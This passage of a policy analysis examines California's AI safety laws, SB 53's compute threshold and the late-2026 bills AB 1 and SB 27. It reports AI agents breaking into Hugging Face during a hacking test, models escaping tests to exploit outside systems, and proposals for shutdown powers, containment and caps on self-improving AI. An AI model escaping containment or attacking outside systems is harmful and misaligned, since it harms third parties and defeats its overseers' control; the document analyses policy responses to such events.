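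Verifiability is a weaker argument than it may seem. Bommasani and colleagues write that the companies that run data centers may be able to verify training compute, but SB 53 doesn't require those companies to report anything, and public estimates of training compute are poor. At present, usually only the developer can tell whether its model is above the threshold, much as employers in New York City decided for themselves whether the hiring software law applied to them.

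The case for replacing the threshold is that it becomes less accurate each year. Efficiency gains and distillation let capable models fall below it, while growing budgets push more models above it that are no longer near the frontier. A fixed number also gives a developer that dislikes the law a clear target to stay under. Updating the number would not solve the problems of distillation or computing at the time of use.

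Bommasani and colleagues recommend against using compute alone and suggest that it may work best as a simple first filter. The EU takes a similar approach, letting the Commission also consider a model's test results, the size of its training data, its energy use, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

California could similarly keep 10^26 as the automatic threshold and add a second route for models that show dangerous capabilities with less training. Developers would still know early that their largest models were covered, and the law could reach an efficient or distilled model once tests showed it had those capabilities. But an official would have to choose the tests and update them as models changed. Legislators took away a narrower power from the Attorney General in 2025, so they may prefer a number they can set themselves, even if it is a worse measure of danger.

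## How California moved from disclosure to proposed safety standards

California lawmakers introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026, 25 days before the Department's first review of SB 53's definitions was due. The bill would change at least two of the three definitions and add safety requirements that SB 53 lacks. The same day, lawmakers introduced SB 27, which would limit how much computing power companies can devote to using AI to build better AI. The first yearly reports from Cal OES and the Attorney General were also due in January, so both bills came before any of the reports that SB 53 requires state agencies to write for lawmakers.

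### From the Hugging Face attack to two bills

The politics of AI safety changed quickly after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In August OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown and for outside monitoring of developers. Several other industry leaders endorsed his call, according to *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters article reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost.

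Newsom signed two laws on outside evaluators that month. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside evaluator.

On September 18 the Governor of California signed an executive order that gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise him on at least four changes:

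- placing independent evaluators inside large developers' labs
- having independent organizations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent losses of control

As Lost Coast Outpost points out, Newsom had vetoed outside audits and a kill switch two years earlier as part of SB 1047.

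Legislators questioned AI executives and experts at another hearing in October, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). On November 10, Ziosi and colleagues published their advice on implementing SB 53. Eight days later, the Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which proposed going well beyond SB 53. The agency added two major proposals that the order hadn't listed: state-written safety standards and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

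Newsom had suggested a special session of the Legislature, but AB 1 and SB 27 will go through the regular one, which begins its main work on January 4, 2027. He leaves office that month, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them. Becerra promises to write standards, independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law in *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of favorable reactions to the November report.

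### What the bills would require

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. It would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 24 hours, and the deadline for alerting an authority when lives are at imminent risk from 24 hours to one hour, according to the sponsor's summary, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It would also extend reporting to losses of control like those that occurred over the summer.

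Under SB 53, Cal OES can do little with a prompt report except warn people. AB 1 would let it issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one, which would make the bill's faster deadlines more useful. If Cal OES had held that power in May, when OpenAI detected irregular activity, it could have demanded the records instead of waiting for the company to interpret them.

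Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. This addresses a real gap, but requiring more frequent tests could cause more escapes unless developers also have to contain the tests properly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, the kind of assessment a legislature might require. The November recommendations partly deal with this risk by calling for verified containment protocols.

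AB 1 would place its heaviest duties, including review by state-assigned evaluators, on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 bases its cutoff on revenue instead. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, which should help the bill's chances.

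SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, is more aggressive. According to Mowshowitz, it would cap the share of a company's computing that can go to AI research, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and require companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. The state could also limit how fast capabilities advance, and officials would adjust the limits over time.

A cap on the share of computing used for research would most restrict companies that do little except research. Suppose, for illustration, that the cap is 20%. A developer with 100 units of computing could use 20 for research. If it bought another 100 units to serve its customers, it could use 40, doubling its research without breaking the cap. A startup with 100 units and few customers might now use 80 for research and would have to cut that to 20. A company could also do more research than the cap allows by classifying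 some of it as something else.

SB 27 would also require monthly reports on models and on how each developer divides its computing between safety research and making AI more capable. Independent evaluators would check the reports, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, so the officials who set the limits would regularly receive checked information. This resembles the plan that did best in the worked example on waiting, in which officials start with a strict rule and use reports to decide whether to relax it.

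A separate package introduced the same day would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### The evidence behind each proposal

The table sorts the reasons officials and sponsors publicly gave for each main proposal. The last column shows where lawmakers could have found a version of each idea before SB 53 took effect.

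| Proposal | Evidence given | Kind of evidence | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| State baseline standards | The year's incidents, advisers' views | Voluntary disclosures, expert judgment | ARI's 2025 proposal |
| Independent testing | The incidents, the 2025 working group | Voluntary disclosures, expert judgment | SB 1047 |
| Wider incident reporting | The Hugging Face attack and SB 53's failure to clearly cover it | Voluntary disclosures, outside investigation | SB 1047 |
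| Emergency shutdown | Agents that escaped from tests | Voluntary disclosures, expert judgment | SB 1047, in part |
| Limits on AI that builds its successors | Companies' plans, private talks, a former employee's account | Expert judgment, companies' statements | None in SB 1047 or SB 53 |
| 10^25 threshold | No reason in Bauer-Kahan's summary | Perhaps other laws | EU AI Act |

The evidence is strongest for wider incident reporting. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), the press release for the September order, names the Hugging Face attack as the kind of event the new definition should include. Bauer-Kahan argues that much of what the public knows about the recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. The proposal would make such reports mandatory.

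The order also mentions "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons", without saying who discovered them. The Governor of California's November announcement refers to "dozens" of incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, far more than the handful that companies and reporters had described by early September. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) lists governments, banks and private companies among the targets, so more cases had evidently become public. But Cal OES has published no count, so outsiders can't check "dozens" against the state's records.

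Newsom's working group was already recommending independent third-party evaluations of AI models in March 2025, six months before he signed SB 53, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). In a California Senate press release, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, traced his law to that recommendation. Law professor Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside advisers on the November report, had argued for years that governments should license private organizations to regulate AI. Her advice may well be right, but she held that view before the summer's incidents.

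The incidents produced a good argument for having the state choose the evaluators. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack but ruled out questions about its own safeguards. An evaluator assigned by the state could ask those questions. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in the Governor of California's collection, said the November report left open who would select and pay the evaluators. AB 1 settles the question of selection by giving that choice to the state.

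The incidents provide less support for an emergency shutdown power than they appear to. Johnson explains that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. But OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only when Hugging Face told it, and no one can order a shutdown in response to an attack they haven't noticed. Better monitoring or containment would have addressed that failure more directly. A shutdown power could still be worth having for a worse case, since it has few drawbacks while officials don't use it. However, the argument for it depends on judgment about what could happen rather than on a known incident in which a company refused to act.

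The limits on self-improvement rest even more on judgment. At a press conference on December 7, Becker said he had learned from talks with AI companies how "terrified" they were of the technology's current path. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said competition was keeping companies from adopting basic safety practices. Both accounts are relevant, and a legislature can't wait for data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But outsiders can't check what companies told Becker in private, and people who leave a company over safety may not hold typical views.

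SB 53's documents could have helped test Adler's claim. A legislator could compare published versions of a company's framework to see whether the company weakened any promises after a rival released a new model. White mentions no such comparison in an account of the press conference. The confidential summaries of internal use might be even more useful, if they describe how much companies already rely on models to do AI research and if legislators ever see them.

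### What SB 53's disclosures contributed

The mandated disclosures do poorly on the four tests of use, though better for some proposals than others.

By September several companies had published frameworks and transparency reports, so some mandated data existed in time. Whether Cal OES had received any incident reports is much less clear. The order mentions the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments only as documents that somebody should verify. Neither the order nor Bauer-Kahan's summary cites anything companies wrote in them.

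There is also no sign that a disclosure changed what a proposal would require. On the fourth test, other sources had already replaced the mandated data.

Confidential reports might have had an influence that nobody outside government can see. Cal OES, which receives them, advised on the November report. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office takes reports from AI companies' employees, is a sponsor of both bills. At the press conference, he said regulators were finding new risks through enforcement. If an employee's report shaped AB 1, Bonta might be unable to say so without exposing the employee. The public record is therefore an incomplete test of whether SB 53 worked, but the possibility of hidden influence isn't evidence that it did.

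The most likely contributor to the later proposals is Cal OES's statement that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statement was a decision about how SB 53 applied, not information a company disclosed under it. It gave lawmakers a clear example of an event the law's definition missed, which helps explain why the order, the November report and AB 1 include wider incident reporting.

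### The argument that SB 53 worked

Supporters of the disclosure-first approach can point out that AB 1 amends SB 53. Its sponsors could reuse terms such as "frontier developer" and "critical safety incident", an existing reporting portal and an existing duty to publish a framework. Without published frameworks, an independent organization would have nothing to verify. Because the Legislature had decided in 2025 that companies should report some incidents, lawmakers could spend the autumn of 2026 debating which ones.

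The law also gave critics a fixed standard for judging companies, as the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers showed. That dispute supports the case for independent verification, although Newsom didn't mention it in his order.

Disclosures deserve less credit for exposing a gap that people already knew about. In September 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, ARI proposed a federal law that would let agencies set and enforce safety standards. Legislators could have found the gap in incident reporting by comparing the July 2025 version of SB 53 with the final law.

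SB 53 may have had political value even if lawmakers learned nothing new from it, because a known gap can stay open for years until an event makes it embarrassing. But this is a narrower claim than the one its supporters made in 2025, when they expected companies' reports to supply evidence. In 2026, the law helped mostly by providing a legal framework that lawmakers could extend.

SB 53 also didn't delay the introduction of the bills. Opponents of new rules could easily have asked California to wait a few weeks for the first yearly reports, but the state's leaders went ahead. The vote in 2027 will be a better test of whether SB 53 becomes an excuse for delay.

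### The argument that the incidents were enough

A simpler explanation is that AI agents attacked other companies, the public became alarmed, and politicians responded. The timing fits this explanation, since Newsom signed his order 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure and lawmakers introduced AB 1 and SB 27 another 80 days later. Newsom also tied his order to the attacks, and designs for most of the proposals already existed. If this explanation is right, the incidents led more politicians to support a strict rule, and SB 53 had little effect.

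Mowshowitz is an example of the shift in opinion. He endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and he doesn't claim to know more than he did then about how well California would run the program.

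One reply is that the same incidents led to no new federal statute. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to the Governor of California's press release. Unlike Congress, California had a disclosure law and moved on to substantive proposals. But the two governments also differed in their politics. President Trump described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to Lost Coast Outpost, and California had been regulating AI for years. The movement that produced SB 53 could easily have produced the 2026 proposals too.

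It would be fairer to look at states with politics like California's but no frontier AI law, and count how many introduce similar bills in 2027. If several do, SB 53 probably wasn't necessary. If they introduce only reporting bills, that would suggest states tend to require disclosure before setting safety standards, and that California started earlier.

It is also possible that California acted because of the incidents and that SB 53 influenced how it responded. Without SB 53, California might have responded to the Hugging Face attack with incident reporting first and left evaluators and standards for later. The proposals on reporting and verification clearly build on SB 53. The limits on self-improvement draw on it much less, since nothing disclosed publicly under the law appears to have prompted them.

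### The time lost after SB 1047

Senator Wiener complains that California had a stronger bill in 2024 and discarded it. The table compares that bill with what came later.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 | Proposals of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | None required | Evaluators inside large developers |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement | The state could also order it |
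| Unreasonably dangerous models | Ban on release | No ban | Safety standards set by the state |
| Incidents that hurt nobody | Reportable if they raised the risk of critical harm | Mostly excluded | Recent losses of control included |
| AI that builds its successors | No limit | No limit | Caps on computing, delays |

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, a requirement that developers be able to shut down their largest models would have taken effect in January 2025, and yearly audits would have begun in January 2026. If AB 1 passes in autumn 2027 and takes effect on the ordinary schedule, its rules would begin in January 2028, three years later than SB 1047's shutdown requirement and two years later than its audits. Legislators could shorten the gap by passing AB 1 as an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

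These figures depend on the version of SB 1047. An earlier version would have started the audits in 2028, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Starting in 2027, it would also have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model, so the state might have adjusted the threshold without a bill like AB 1.

It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban on use had an exception for reasonable evaluation of the model. OpenAI could have argued that its hacking test qualified. A shutdown mechanism would have been useless until OpenAI knew about the attack. The audits were the most likely to prevent it, because an auditor might have noticed that the test environment wasn't secure.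 But the auditor would have been checking compliance with SB 1047, including the company's own safety protocol. If the protocol had few requirements for containing tests, a diligent auditor could have found the company compliant.

SB 1047's wider reporting duty, with its 72-hour deadline, might have helped more, because it could have alerted the state to the irregular activity in May. But OpenAI would first have had to agree that the activity increased the risk of critical harm.

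Defenders of Newsom's veto can also point to what changed while California waited. Lost Coast Outpost notes that more of the industry now supports outside evaluations, and that OpenAI and Anthropic say they will commit to them. A mandate is easier to carry out when companies have already tried the practice. SB 1047 also had no provision on AI that builds its successors, which now worries many experts more than anything the bill covered. Both points favor some patience, but neither benefit came from SB 53's disclosures. Companies tried outside evaluators voluntarily, and the concern about self-improvement came largely from experts and companies' own statements.

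Wiener's complaint is therefore mainly an argument against the veto. By 2025 the same governor was unlikely to sign a bill like SB 1047, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law. The California Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as a deliberately "light-touch" bill that would carry out the advice of the governor's own working group. Disclosure would have delayed California only if it had replaced a substantive law that Newsom would have signed, and no such bill is known. The record does weaken Newsom's stated reason for the veto. He wanted an empirical analysis to guide the rules, and two years later his advisers recommended several of SB 1047's measures, based mostly on evidence that did not come from disclosure laws.

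### Objections to the proposals

*California's AI Contradiction*, from the free-market think tank R Street, accuses Newsom of abandoning his own demand for "empirical evidence and science" by signing an executive order without such a basis eighteen months after the veto. The order preceded the November 2026 report, but the argument also applies to parts of the report's plan. It is weak against wider incident reporting, which responds to documented events, and much stronger against a numerical cap on research computing, because nobody has shown that any particular percentage would make AI development safe.

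Supporters of SB 27 can answer that a legislature doesn't need to prove the exact number before it acts, especially when the possible harm is very large and officials can change the number later. That argument holds only if officials revise the limits when they learn more. A company that built its business around a 20% cap might lobby to keep it, and officials could find it easier to tighten a limit after an incident than to loosen one after a year without incidents.

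Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about using a share of computing as a measure. Several other OpenAI employees welcomed the two bills. They were speaking for themselves, so their support doesn't show what the company will do when its lobbyists see the details.

Another objection Mowshowitz expects is that the bills are regulatory capture, with heavy rules protecting the largest companies from competition. He replies that the serious restrictions apply only to frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This reply is convincing for SB 27's limits but less so for the baseline standards, because the large companies have the staff to influence how officials write them and could push for practices they already follow. The lower computing threshold would also bring more companies under AB 1's general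 duties, even if the $100 million test spared them the heaviest ones.

The remaining dispute is whether a state should do this at all. Developers train one model and sell it across the country, so if Cal OES ordered a company to shut a model down, a hospital in Ohio could lose access to it. Two states might also give a company conflicting orders during the same emergency. The federal government has better access to secret intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, which would help it judge how dangerous a model is. Trump, by contrast, wants faster AI development to compete with China and opposes a slowdown by any government.

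Newsom agrees that the country needs a national standard. He wants Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz thinks the problem has become so urgent that telling California to wait for a federal bill is no longer credible. The case for federal rather than state rules therefore depends partly on whether Congress is likely to pass any.

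Companies could also challenge the state rules in court for regulating business outside California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. That decision makes these challenges harder, but the law covered only pork sold in California. An order to stop a model everywhere, or a cap on research done in a Texas data center, would control what companies do outside the state. California could more easily defend an order from Cal OES to contain a model at a company's San Francisco offices.
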